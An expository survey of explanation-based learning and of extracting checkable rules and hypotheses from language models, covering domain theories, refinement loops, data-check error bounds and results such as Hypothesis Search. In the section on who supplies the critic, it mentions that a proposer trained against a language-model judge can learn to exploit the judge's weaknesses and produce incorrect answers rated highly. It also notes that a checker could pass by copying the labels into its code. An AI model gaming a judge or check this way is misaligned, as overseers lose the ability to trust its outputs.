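# Extracting explicit rules and hypotheses from language models to obtain checkable domain theories

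## What explanation-based learning could prove, and what it took for granted

Extracting explicit rules from a language model means having it write down what it has learned about a subject as if-then rules, programs or plain-language hypotheses that a person or another program can check. Explanation-based learning, a branch of machine learning that took shape in the 1980s, sets a demanding standard for such rules. An explanation-based program learned a general rule from a single example and supplied a proof of the rule. The proof started from a domain theory, a written set of rules and facts about a subject from which a program can derive conclusions.

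Most learning programs of that period instead compared many examples of a concept, looked for shared features, and built a definition from them. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) called such methods similarity-based in *Explanation-Based Generalization*. A similarity-based program has to generalize from the examples it has processed to all the others, and it cannot justify doing so.

Ellman's 1989 survey, *Explanation-Based Learning*, illustrates the alternative with the card game Hearts, where players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. Because the student already knows the game, one example from a teacher is enough to learn a general rule. The teacher, who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, must follow the eight of hearts and plays the seven. The student works out that winning this trick would cost points, that high cards are a liability later, and that the seven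 is the highest heart sure to lose. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score or the trick number, so the student can drop them and keep this rule: whenever a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card guaranteed to lose.

### The four inputs

Mitchell and colleagues brought several earlier programs under one procedure, explanation-based generalization. It needs four inputs:

- The goal concept is a definition of the thing to learn, in terms too abstract for direct use.
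- The training example is one case that falls under the goal concept, with a description of its features.
- The domain theory is the set of rules and facts that can explain why the example falls under the concept.
- The operationality criterion fixes the vocabulary of the learned rule. The rule must use terms that are easy to evaluate, such as the features in the description of the example.

Without the operationality criterion there would be nothing to learn, since the goal concept is already a correct definition of itself. In another of the paper's examples, the goal concept defines a cup by function, as an open, stable vessel that a person can lift. A vision system cannot detect "liftable" in an image, so the learned definition has to use features it can detect, such as a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that points upward.

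### A box on an end table

The paper's main worked example concerns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The goal concept, SAFE-TO-STACK, counts x as safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, the two objects have different owners, and the description gives no weight for either. The domain theory has four lines:

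- An object with volume v and density d weighs v × d.
- If one object weighs w1, another weighs w2, and w1 is less than w2, then the first is lighter than the second.
- An end table weighs 5. (This is a default, to use when nothing better is available.)
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The procedure first builds the proof. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the end table weighs 5 by default. The box is therefore lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack. The procedure discards colours and owners because the proof doesn't use them.

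It then carries the goal back through the proof, a step that Mitchell and colleagues call regression. At each rule the procedure asks what would have to hold, for objects in general, for that rule to deliver the line above it:

1. For x to be safe to stack on y, it is enough that x is lighter than y.
2. For x to be lighter than y, it is enough that x weighs some w1, y weighs some w2, and w1 is less than w2.
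3. For x to weigh w1, it is enough that x has volume v and density d, and then w1 is v × d.
4. For y to weigh w2, it is enough that y is an end table, and then w2 is 5.
5. No rule in the theory has "less than" as its conclusion, so that condition stays, with the new values filled in: v × d is less than 5.

The remaining conditions give the learned rule: if x has volume v and density d, v × d is less than 5, and y is an end table, then x is safe to stack on y.

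Replacing the names in the example with variables would not alone have produced this rule. If the procedure had replaced only the names of the two objects, the rule would have covered only things of volume exactly 1 and density exactly 0.1. Replacing the numbers as well, with no condition linking them, would have allowed an object of any weight, even an anvil. The proof supplies the condition that volume times density stay below 5. A similarity-based program would have had to find that condition among a vast number of simpler candidates, including, as Mitchell and colleagues remark, whether the owners of the two objects are of different sex.

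The learned rule is narrower than the goal concept. It doesn't apply to desks or shelves, and it doesn't cover a heavy box on a sturdy table, because the proof for this example used "lighter" and never used "not fragile". Covering those cases would require another example with another proof.

### What the proof guarantees

Anyone who accepts the domain theory and the definition of the goal has to accept the rule, so within its scope the rule holds without further testing. For example, a box of volume 20 and density 0.2 weighs 4, and the steps that worked for the first box work again with these numbers.

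The proof does not guarantee that its premises are true. If a particular end table weighs 2, the rule still approves putting a box weighing 4 on it, because the theory gives end tables a weight of 5. Each step of the derivation is valid, but the derivation assumes that weight and so cannot test it. It cannot test the definition of safety either. Read literally, the definition lets a box weighing 4.9 go on top of a fragile glass end table, since being lighter is sufficient. Whether that counts as "safe" depends on what whoever wrote the definition intended.

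In a sense, the program also learned nothing, because the rule could be derived from the domain theory before the program saw the box. Ellman says that explanation-based generalization doesn't change the theory's deductive closure, which is everything that follows from its statements in any number of steps. Mitchell and colleagues accept the point but find it somewhat misleading. The rules of chess imply the best strategy, but a person who has just read them is still far from playing well. The program gains a shortcut, although a large stock of shortcuts can slow it down.

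The written theory had another advantage, which did not involve proof. Ellman notes that human experts can read such a theory and judge it before a program processes any examples. For instance, a reader who knows roughly how much end tables weigh could object to the theory's figure of 5.

### Incomplete, intractable and inconsistent theories

Explanation-based learning assumes a domain theory good enough to prove things from. Mitchell and colleagues thought this assumption unrealistic for most real-world learning tasks, and named three ways a theory can fall short.

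An incomplete theory lacks the rules to finish the proof. Theories of the weather and the stock market are examples. No available economic theory can prove why a company's shares doubled over twelve months, but economic theory can still suggest that the company's cash on hand may matter and that its president's middle initial probably does not. Such hints can narrow the search for a rule.

In an intractable theory, a proof exists but takes too much computation to find. Quantum physics is a fairly complete theory of boxes and tables, but it is impractical for deciding whether to stack them. The rules of chess determine in principle whether moving a pawn to king four is a good opening, but no program could derive the answer. People instead use approximations, such as the rule that a king surrounded by many friendly pieces is in no danger. Such approximations are usable because they omit details,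 so a proof based on one holds in the real game only to the extent that the approximation does.

An inconsistent theory yields contradictory conclusions, as the paper's own SAFE-TO-STACK theory does. If the end table has a volume of 10 and a density of 0.3, it weighs 3 by the multiplication rule but 5 by the default. A box weighing 4 can then be proved both lighter and heavier than the table. Four lines were enough to produce this contradiction, and Mitchell and colleagues expected the problem to be common because theories in many domains rely on defaults.

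A theory can be complete, tractable and consistent but still wrong about the world, a problem that is not among the three. Mitchell and colleagues wanted methods for improving a theory as learning proceeds, and they discussed combining proofs with evidence from many examples. But the basic procedure assumes that the premises are true.

DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in the next issue of the same journal with *Explanation-Based Learning*, objecting mostly to the generalizing step. They thought the procedure often stays too close to its example. Suppose the domain theory gives ashtrays a default weight of 1, and one ashtray's density is unknown. The learned stacking rule requires a volume and a density, so it cannot be applied to the ashtray, even though the ashtray's weight follows from the theory in one step. They wanted a learner to take account of what its problem-solving component can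 already do, and to replace incidental details with more general knowledge that it already has.

They also found a gap in the procedure as published. One of their examples is a proof that a depressed man who has bought a gun will kill himself. Carrying the goal back through this proof yields the right conditions but leaves the conclusion in its original form, that some person x kills some person y. The proof supports only the case where x and y are the same person, and discovering this takes a second pass through the proof. Mitchell and Mahadevan had described that second pass in separate work of 1985. So the guarantee depends on a correct generalizing program as well as a correct theory.

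Their best-known case is a cup with the handle of a suitcase, like a small pail. It meets the functional definition of a cup because that kind of handle makes a suitcase liftable, but a person cannot easily hold it and drink from it at once. The theory is too simple, and the derived rule is too broad. DeJong and Mooney proposed that a program that runs into such a failure search its proof for the step responsible, in this case the one that puts the drinker's hand in the way. The program can do this only if it has saved the proof.

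### The language model as an unwritten theory

Mitchell and colleagues ended with the open question of where the inputs, including the domain theory, come from. In practice, researchers wrote the theories by hand. DeJong and Mooney mention that getting human experts to put their knowledge into words had already become a bottleneck in building knowledge-based systems.

A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which hold whatever the model retains about end tables, share prices or cups. Because nobody has to enter this knowledge line by line, language models seem like the remedy for the most common problem in explanation-based learning, a missing rule.

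Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, spent $14,000 getting GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write out its factual knowledge as short statements of the form subject, relation, object. They asked the model for statements about one subject, then did the same for each new name that appeared in its answers. This produced 100 million statements, whereas the stacking theory of 1986 had four lines. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, count about 6 million entities in the collection, including 1.2 million people, and describe it as comparable in size to established databases such as DBpedia.

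A language model's knowledge is not written out as statements until someone asks for them. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues describe the factual knowledge of language models as "inaccessible to ad-hoc browsing". Explanation-based generalization matches a goal against the conclusion of a written rule, then replaces the goal with that rule's conditions. A model's weights contain no written rules for this method to match or for an expert to dispute.

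A milder version of the same difficulty appears in the 1986 literature, milder because the cases behind the explanations were at least recorded. Winston's program ANALOGY, the source of the cup example, had a library of annotated cases but no general rules. It explained why a cup with a flat bottom is stable by comparing it to a brick with a flat bottom. Mitchell and colleagues judged that this produced a plausible explanation but no proof, and that the program had no valid basis for generalizing from it. ANALOGY generalized anyway, in effect assuming a general rule behind every case.

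Asking a model to describe its own knowledge is a poor substitute for inspecting it. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, it answered men. In the statements drawn from GPT-4.1, women outnumber men by 1.16 to 1, though this comparison is rough because only about 22% of the people in the collection have a recorded gender. The answers also vary between runs. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes an experiment that gave a model the same request about the engineer Vannevar Bush 100 times. The model returned about 21 statements in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. The 52 shorter lists alone contained 79 different statements. The list of premises obtained this way therefore depends on the run, whereas a written theory has a fixed list.

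Writing the statements down restores part of what was missing, because people and programs can then search, count and compare them. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* found 61,000 statements naming a company's parent, but only 6,000 of these had the matching statement that the parent owns the subsidiary. Ghosh and colleagues found statements in both directions for only 16% of marriages. When they went back to GPT-4.1 and asked for 100 of the missing statements, it gave the right spouse 9% of the time. Some defects come from the extraction rather than the model. Of 50 statements that Ghosh and colleagues could not verify by hand, 9 had a garbled relation, probably because the software had merged relations with similar names.

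Ghosh and colleagues put the accuracy of the collection at 75%, using a second language model as judge and web search results as evidence. For a later collection, described in *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) extracted 38.4 million statements from a language model, taking more care over which names refer to the same thing. Human checkers rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 as true. The two figures come from different judges and extraction methods, so the gap between them does not measure progress in the models. Both error rates are a problem for proofs, because a proof needs every premise to be true. If errors were independent, a derivation from four statements would have entirely true premises about 32% of the time at the lower accuracy and about 80% at the higher. GPTKB 2.0 also records how each statement entered the collection, including the candidates the model considered when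 it matched a name, but this record does not show whether the statement is true.

### Rules that a computer can run

These collections consist almost entirely of facts. The work in the stacking proof was done mostly by rules, and rules call for a format that a computer can execute. One such format is the logic program, a set of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions when somebody supplies the facts. In Prolog, the best-known language for logic programs, the stacking theory looks like this:

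```
safe_to_stack(X, Y) :- lighter(X, Y).
lighter(X, Y) :- weight(X, W1), weight(Y, W2), W1 < W2.
weight(X, W) :- volume(X, V), density(X, D), W is V * D.
weight(X, 5) :- end_table(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Given the box's volume and density, and that the other object is an end table, Prolog can determine whether the box is safe to stack. It works backwards from the question through the rules, much as a person looking for the proof would. DeJong and Mooney describe the proofs in explanation-based generalization as trees of Horn clauses, which are rules with a single conclusion, and Prolog programs consist of the same kind of rule. Ellman lists a 1987 version of the method for such clauses, called PROLOG-EBG.

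A solver is a program that uses fixed procedures to work out what a set of logical statements implies, or whether they can all be true together. Prolog does the first in a limited way. When the end table is listed as weighing both 3 and 5, Prolog tries the first weight, fails to show that a box weighing 4 is lighter, then tries the second and approves the stack without reporting the conflict. A solver that also has the statement "no object has two different weights" can report that the set is contradictory, but it cannot determine which weight is right.

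*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) joins the two halves most directly. GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned AI", the rule-based kind. The paper describes a system that prompts a language model for knowledge about a subject and saves the answers as a Prolog file. Conclusions then follow from the written lines by fixed steps, as they did in 1986, and an expert can read the lines and dispute them. But the lines now come from a model that can be wrong, may give a different list tomorrow, and cannot guarantee that its output is correct. Does making the model write its rules down restore the whole proof, or only the part that begins once somebody has accepted the premises?

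## Which checks can replace a proof from a trusted theory

Writing the rules down makes it possible to check whether a conclusion follows from the premises, but not whether the premises are true. Premises that come from a language model therefore need a separate test.

In most methods for extracting rules from language models, the model acts as a proposer. It writes a hypothesis, which is a candidate rule or theory that nobody has accepted yet, and a separate checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the proposer receives a report of the failure and writes a new version. This refinement loop continues until the checker accepts a version or the attempts run out. The proposer can be unreliable because we trust the result for having passed the check. How much trust the result deserves therefore depends on what the checker tests.

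### Derivation, data and meaning

A derivation check tests whether a conclusion follows from the stated rules, but not whether the premises are true. It needs rules in a formal language and a program that applies them, such as a Prolog interpreter. The proofs in explanation-based learning were derivation checks.

A data check tests whether the rules give the right results on recorded examples. For the stacking theory, it needs a record of box and table pairs that shows whether each stack was safe. If the record includes a box weighing 4 that crushed a table weighing 2, the stacking rule fails. The failure doesn't show which line of the theory is wrong, and passing the check doesn't show that the theory is right about cases missing from the record.

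A meaning check tests whether a formal rule matches what its author meant or what its source text states. The 1986 definition of safety ignores fragility whenever the box is the lighter object. A derivation check doesn't detect this fault, and neither does a data check if nobody recorded a fragile table. Finding it takes a person who knows what "safe" was supposed to mean, or a text to compare the rule with. A rule can pass a meaning check and still be false, for instance if the expert mistakenly believed that all end tables weigh 5.

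### Explanations from a theory that nobody trusts yet

The scheme is older than language models. In *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) wanted to let experts write a "quick and dirty" theory and leave the corrections to a program. Mitchell and colleagues had already named gaps, contradictions and unmanageable proofs as signs of an imperfect theory. Rajamoney and DeJong added another sign that a program can detect, which is that it finds several explanations when only one can be true.

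In Rajamoney and DeJong's example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collects in a second container. The theory doesn't include the boiling points, so the program constructs three explanations: the alcohol boils first, the water boils first, or the two boil together. Each explanation follows from its assumption, and the program can't determine which is correct by reasoning further from the same theory. Their remedy was to have the program design an experiment, such as a test to identify the liquid, and add the result to the theory. The paper outlines research in progress and doesn't report how well the repairs worked.

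Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, used a domain theory in which some statements were not yet believed. Suppose somebody tells the program that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program can explain this from "dolphins are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", even if it had treated dolphins as fish. It could have built the same explanation without hearing about Fred, but there would have been little reason to believe it. The example provides that reason, so the program can store what it learned as believed.

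In ordinary explanation-based learning, the example is not logically necessary, as critics had pointed out. In Rosenbloom and Aasman's version, the example filters explanations, and without it the program would have no way to choose which ones to keep. In the extreme case, they write, the theory could be a generator of every possible statement, none of them believed, and only the examples would determine which statements to keep. A language model is fairly close to such a generator, because it can produce statements on almost any subject with no guarantee that they are true.

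A single example is a weak check, though. "Dolphins are birds" and "birds are warm-blooded" explain Fred's warm blood equally well. Rosenbloom and Aasman therefore required a theory that generates only plausible explanations, so whoever writes the theory must do some of the work of ruling out implausible ones.

They also used Soar, a general architecture for problem-solving programs, to show how several examples narrow the choice. The task was to learn which objects count as "good". The first good object was a large wheeled square, so the definition could require wheels, or just mobility, or nothing about movement, with similar options for shape and size. The second was a large ellipse on tracks, which ruled out requiring wheels or any kind of polygon. The third object, a large stationary rectangle, was not good, so mobility had to matter. The program concluded that good objects are mobile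 and can have any shape, but it could not determine whether they had to be large, because all three objects were large.

### Repairing a theory from examples

Other researchers used recorded examples to correct the theory itself. In *Augmenting Domain Theory for Explanation-Based Generalization*, Ali (1989) described a program that could add missing rules, and said that finding and removing wrong ones would be a useful next step. Ourston and Mooney (1990) presented a system called EITHER, which could do both, in *Changing the Rules*. EITHER takes an imperfect theory and correctly labelled examples, and looks for a small revision that makes the theory classify every example correctly.

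Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, demonstrate the procedure on the cup theory. In their version, a cup has to be graspable, and there are three ways to be graspable: having a handle, being small and made of styrofoam, or being small and ceramic. Suppose the rule about handles is missing. With six labelled examples, three of them cups, the repair goes as follows:

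1. EITHER tries to prove each example's label from the theory. Two cups with handles fail, because nothing makes them graspable.
2. It looks for the fewest conditions whose removal would complete the failed proofs. Dropping "small" from the rule for ceramic objects would be enough.
3. It tries this change on all six examples. An object that isn't a cup now passes as one, so EITHER rejects the change.
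4. It hands the two failed cups and the three non-cups to ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. A handle is the only single feature that separates the two groups, so EITHER adds the rule that an object with a handle is graspable.

The failed proofs thus show where the theory needs a repair, and the examples determine what the repair should be.

Mooney and Ourston then tried EITHER on a theory of 11 rules for recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The original theory recognized none of 53 promoters and correctly rejected all 53 other sequences, for an accuracy of 50%. Revision raised accuracy on examples not used for training by 35 percentage points. ID3, which used no theory, needed over 60 more training examples than EITHER to reach 75%. One revision removed a condition about the DNA's conformation, and the biologist who had encoded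 the theory agreed that the condition had been weakly justified. He could judge the change because the revised theory still consisted of readable rules. A neural network built from the same original theory was somewhat more accurate, at 92% with 105 training examples, but the rules extracted from it were much more complicated.

A second test used expert rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. The original rules, which put numerical weights on symptoms, were right 73% of the time. Converting them to plain if-then rules cut their accuracy to 12.3%, the kind of translation loss that a meaning check is meant to detect. Matching cases to rules more flexibly raised accuracy to 51%, and EITHER's revisions added another 26 percentage points.

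EITHER comes with a proof that the revised theory fits all its training examples if they are labeled correctly. However, the revised DNA theory was still wrong on about 15% of new examples.

### Language models as proposers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argued for the same division of labour when language models are used for planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. They held that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans by themselves, but encode enough knowledge of most subjects to generate good candidate plans.

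In an LLM-Modulo system, a language model writes a plan and external critics test it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible at its point in the plan or whether a trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these can be language models too. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, which may contain only "try again" or may list every error found. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

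The system is sound, meaning it returns only correct plans, to the extent that its hard critics are sound. Whether it finds a plan depends on the model's suggestions. Kambhampati and colleagues report results in Blocks World, a standard test in which a program rearranges stacks of blocks, with a plan-checking program called VAL as the critic. Accuracy rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version that disguises the names of actions and objects, accuracy reached only about 10% because the model seldom suggested a workable plan, but any plan the system returned had passed VAL.

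Newer results contradict the claim that language models cannot plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Newer results also weaken the claim that language models cannot check their own plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, check its own plans action by action and revise those it judged faulty. With no external critic, its accuracy on Blocks World problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. A smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve on these problems.

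Despite both results, a guarantee still requires the external critic. About one in ten of the final plans in the Blocks World test was still wrong, and identifying them required VAL. Corrêa and colleagues also ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed.

### Who supplies the critic?

The strongest objection to LLM-Modulo is that it assumes a reliable critic, which Bohnet and colleagues consider unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that if a simulator serves as the critic, "someone has to write that simulator too". VAL works from a written theory of when each action is possible and what it changes. They answer that a human expert can draft this theory with a language model's help and approve it, once for each domain, after which VAL can check any number of plans.

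The plan validator VAL works well for plans because it can show that a plan conforms to the theory, much as a proof shows that a stacking rule follows from the weights. This doesn't carry over to domain theories. When the theory is itself the hypothesis, checking it against itself can at most reveal contradictions and gaps. The remaining options are to check it against recorded results, new experiments, or the judgment of someone who knows the subject.

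Kambhampati and colleagues found that a language model could write the critic itself for several constraints in a travel-planning task. This looks harder in mathematics. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that call for constructive proofs, reports that language models failed in early trials to write correct checkers for its problems. When OpenAI's o3-mini instead received detailed feedback on its mistakes from correct, human-written checkers, its score rose from 60.54% to 66.94%.

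*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a model write checkers as short Python functions and tunes them on labelled examples. It instructs the model not to copy the labels into the code, because such a checker would score perfectly on those examples and be useless on others. A checker obtained this way is also a hypothesis that has passed a check against data.

Using a second language model as the judge carries a different risk. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a proposer trained against such a judge can learn to exploit its systematic weaknesses and produce incorrect answers that it rates highly. Where no trusted theory exists, checking therefore depends heavily on how much labelled examples can establish.

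### What passing a data check shows

Suppose a proposer writes k candidate rules, and someone then draws m fresh examples independently from the same distribution. A rule's error is the probability that it gets a new example from that distribution wrong.

Consider a candidate whose error is greater than some value ε. It gets one example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and all m examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of k such candidates gets through is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most k × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives:

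```
error ≤ (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every candidate that passes all m examples. The result is standard in learning theory, and *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) traces results of this type to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

With 64 candidates, 100 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (4.16 + 3.00) / 100, or 7.2%. Lowering it to 1% would take 716 examples. The number of candidates matters much less, since doubling it to 128 adds only 0.7 percentage points. With three examples the formula gives 238%, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 100%. Even using (1 − ε)^m instead of its approximation e^(−εm), the bound would be 91%.

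The formula treats all candidates alike. A second version gives each candidate h a weight p(h), called a prior, which somebody must fix before drawing the examples. The weights may add up to at most 1. Each candidate then gets its own share of the permitted risk, δ × p(h), and the same steps lead to:

```
error ≤ (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

For a candidate with a prior of 2^−20, about one in a million, 100 examples give a bound of 16.9%. If all 64 candidates have a prior of 1/64, the formula reduces to the earlier one. The advantage is that nobody has to list the candidates beforehand, as long as the method of assigning weights is fixed.

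One common choice is to give shorter programs more weight. Singhal and colleagues use a bound of this type that grows with program length. By their formula, a program of 100 characters from an alphabet of 128 would need almost 5,000 examples for a bound of 10%. A language model's probability of writing a given program can also serve as a prior, if neither its training data nor its prompt contains the test examples. A program the model is likely to write then needs fewer examples than its length would suggest.

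Singhal and colleagues also tested a model's proposed rules separately from generating them. They gave the model 100 labelled examples of an unknown rule, had it write up to five programs, and chose the one with the fewest mistakes on another 100 examples, without giving the model feedback from this second set. OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, with access to tools, reached 100% accuracy on 10,000 further examples in 10 of 13 tasks, including recognizing 100-digit prime numbers. It did no better than chance on a task based on the cryptographic function SHA-256.

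If one of five programs passes all 100 held-out examples, the first formula limits its error to 4.6% at δ = 0.05. If the best program makes some mistakes, a looser standard bound allows its true error to be up to 15 percentage points higher than its observed error.

### When the proposer has seen the test examples

The argument fails if the proposer is given the test examples before it writes the candidates. For example, a program that stores the 100 examples with their answers and replies "safe" to everything else will pass all 100, however poor its other answers are. The bound of (1 − ε)^m on a bad candidate's probability of passing no longer applies, because the candidate was written to fit these examples.

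A refinement loop can cause the same problem more gradually. If the checker returns only "failed", the bound still holds, with k as the maximum number of attempts. The proposer's next candidate doesn't depend on which examples failed, so the whole sequence of candidates could have been written out beforehand. But most loops return the failed examples, since these are the most useful feedback.

The bound can be adapted to such a loop, but it becomes looser. Suppose the checker returns one failed example per round, for up to five revisions, from a set of 100. The final rule may depend on any five of the examples, so only the other 95 still test it, and the calculation has to allow for roughly 10 billion ways the checker could have returned those five. The upper limit on the error is then about 27%, compared with 3% for a single rule written without using the examples. It is usually simpler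 to run the loop on one set of examples and keep a second set for a single test at the end.

Testing language models is also difficult because the test examples may have been in the training data. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems partly for this reason. They also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, but in four of the eight domains Gemini 3.1 Pro still consistently recognized familiar puzzles, such as Sokoban, from their structure alone.

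### One source of examples, or every case in the theory

Even a properly conducted data check applies only to the distribution its examples came from. Suppose one box in a thousand contains an anvil, and a candidate rule wrongly approves those boxes because it approves every box. A sample of 100 boxes has a 90% chance of containing no anvil, so the rule will probably pass. The 7.2% bound on its error is still correct, because the actual error is 0.1%. But the bound no longer applies if the rule is used in a blacksmith's workshop, where anvils are common.

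*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for learning programs from examples. Its held-out examples came from a different distribution than the others, so the paper does not present the difference in scores as a measure of how well the programs generalize. It also notes that passing the training examples guarantees nothing about branches of a program that those examples never reached. If such a branch produces the wrong type of output, a built-in check catches the error, but only once the program is in use.

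Rules sometimes work well outside the distribution on which they passed a check. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, some programs written from inputs of length 10 remained accurate at length 100. The bound for length 10 did not guarantee this. These programs remained accurate because their code expressed a rule that works for any length.

A proof doesn't depend on how often a case occurs. The 1986 stacking rule holds even for boxes that nobody has recorded, provided that end tables weigh 5. A data check can show that this figure is wrong if the sample includes a table lighter than 5 that gave way under a box the rule had approved.

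## Proposing rules in words and testing them as programs

A language model can state a rule in ordinary words, but checking the rule against data requires a version that a computer can run. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) uses both forms. A language model guesses a rule in English and translates it into Python, and the system runs the program on the examples. The model can express the main idea in English without coding details, and the Python program then turns that idea into exact predictions.

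Their main test used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The task is to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

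### From 64 guesses to one program

The procedure for one puzzle goes as follows:

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, receives the example pairs as grids of numbers, along with two other puzzles whose rules people have written out. It writes 64 hypotheses in English.
2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 hypotheses into 8.
3. For each of the 8, GPT-4 writes 8 Python programs, which makes 64 programs.
4. The system runs the programs on the example pairs. If one reproduces every output grid exactly, the system uses it to predict the answer for the new grid.
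5. If none does, GPT-4 receives each program with its error message, or with an example it got wrong, and revises it. After three rounds without success, the system uses the program that gets the most examples right.

The second step saves money. Testing one hypothesis cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle.

In one puzzle, an 8-by-8 black grid contains a small coloured shape, and the output shows that shape twice, side by side. One of GPT-4's hypotheses describes the shape as a 2-by-2 square with a missing corner and gives the output size as 3 by 6. In shortened form, the program for it is:

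```
def transform(grid):
    r, c = np.nonzero(grid)
    shape = grid[r.min():r.max()+1, c.min():c.max()+1]
    return np.hstack((shape, shape))
```

The program finds the coloured cells, cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains them, and puts two copies next to each other. This is correct, but the hypothesis gets the sizes wrong, since two copies of a 2-by-2 shape would fill a 2-by-4 grid, not a 3-by-6 one. The program still works because it measures the shape instead of taking its size from the description. A person had also picked this hypothesis as correct. The data check covers only the program, so anyone relying on the English version still needs a meaning check.

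### Where the method failed

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on 100 puzzles from ARC's public training set. GPT-4 solved 17% when it gave the answer grid directly and 23% when it wrote 64 programs with no hypotheses in words. The full procedure, with condensed hypotheses, solved 30%. This rose to 33% when a person picked a correct hypothesis from the 64, if there was one, and to 45% when descriptions written by people replaced GPT-4's hypotheses.

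GPT-4 had produced a correct hypothesis for 49 of the 100 puzzles, and 33 of those, about two thirds, led to a correct program. In other words, 51 puzzles failed for lack of a correct hypothesis and 16 failed in translation. These numbers make guessing the rule look like the main obstacle, but the human-written descriptions suggest otherwise. They spared GPT-4 the guessing on all 100 puzzles, and it still failed on 55. Apparently, most of the puzzles whose rules GPT-4 couldn't guess were also puzzles it couldn't program when somebody told it the rule. (Wang and colleagues call 33% "on par" with the human-written version, which is hard to square with a gap of 12 percentage points.)

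Wording caused some of the translation failures. For one puzzle, the human description mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4 wrote a program that treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4's own hypothesis described the pattern as a 3-by-3 square, which led to a correct program. People can leave out such details when they write for other people, who will understand what they mean.

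The written rules would have helped little if they had not been run as programs. GPT-4 solved only 19% of the puzzles when it applied the human-written descriptions itself, compared with 45% when the descriptions were run as Python programs. Feedback also helped, mostly in the first round. With human-written descriptions, accuracy rose from 38% before any revision to 44% after one round, then levelled off at 45%.

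Stating hypotheses in words first helped on some other tasks but not all. On 100 tasks that turn one list of numbers into another, GPT-4 got 31% right when answering directly, 59% when writing programs alone, and 69% when writing hypotheses and then programs. On 89 text-editing tasks of the kind that spreadsheets automate, it got 94.3% right with or without hypotheses in words.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

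Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, examined the difference between finding a rule and applying it more closely. In their refinement loop, GPT-4 proposes five rules, and an interpreter, a separate program that applies rules to inputs, scores each one on the examples GPT-4 has seen. The best rule goes back to GPT-4 with a list of the examples it got wrong, for up to three rounds. The final score comes from held-out examples. They used four kinds of task:

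- In ACRE, certain objects switch on a light. The rule lists which objects do so, which don't, and which remain undetermined. Each task has 6 examples to learn from and 4 held out.
- In MiniSCAN, commands in invented words stand for sequences of colours. For instance, if "siun" means blue and "mcneilt" repeats whatever comes before it three times, then "siun mcneilt" means blue, blue, blue. GPT-4 writes grammar rules, and a parser applies them. Each task has 14 examples and 10 held out.
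- In List Functions, a rule turns one list of numbers into another. GPT-4 states the rule in English and then translates it into Python. Each task has 8 examples and 8 held out.
- MiniARC has ARC-style puzzles on 5-by-5 grids, with rules in the same form as for List Functions. Each task has 3 examples and 3 held out.

Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4, instead of the interpreter, apply the finished rules. The table gives the share of tasks in which all held-out examples were answered correctly.

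| Task | Direct answers | Rules run by the interpreter | Same rules applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28% | 59% | 47% |
| MiniSCAN | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| List Functions | 39.6% | 61.2% | 50% |
| MiniARC | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

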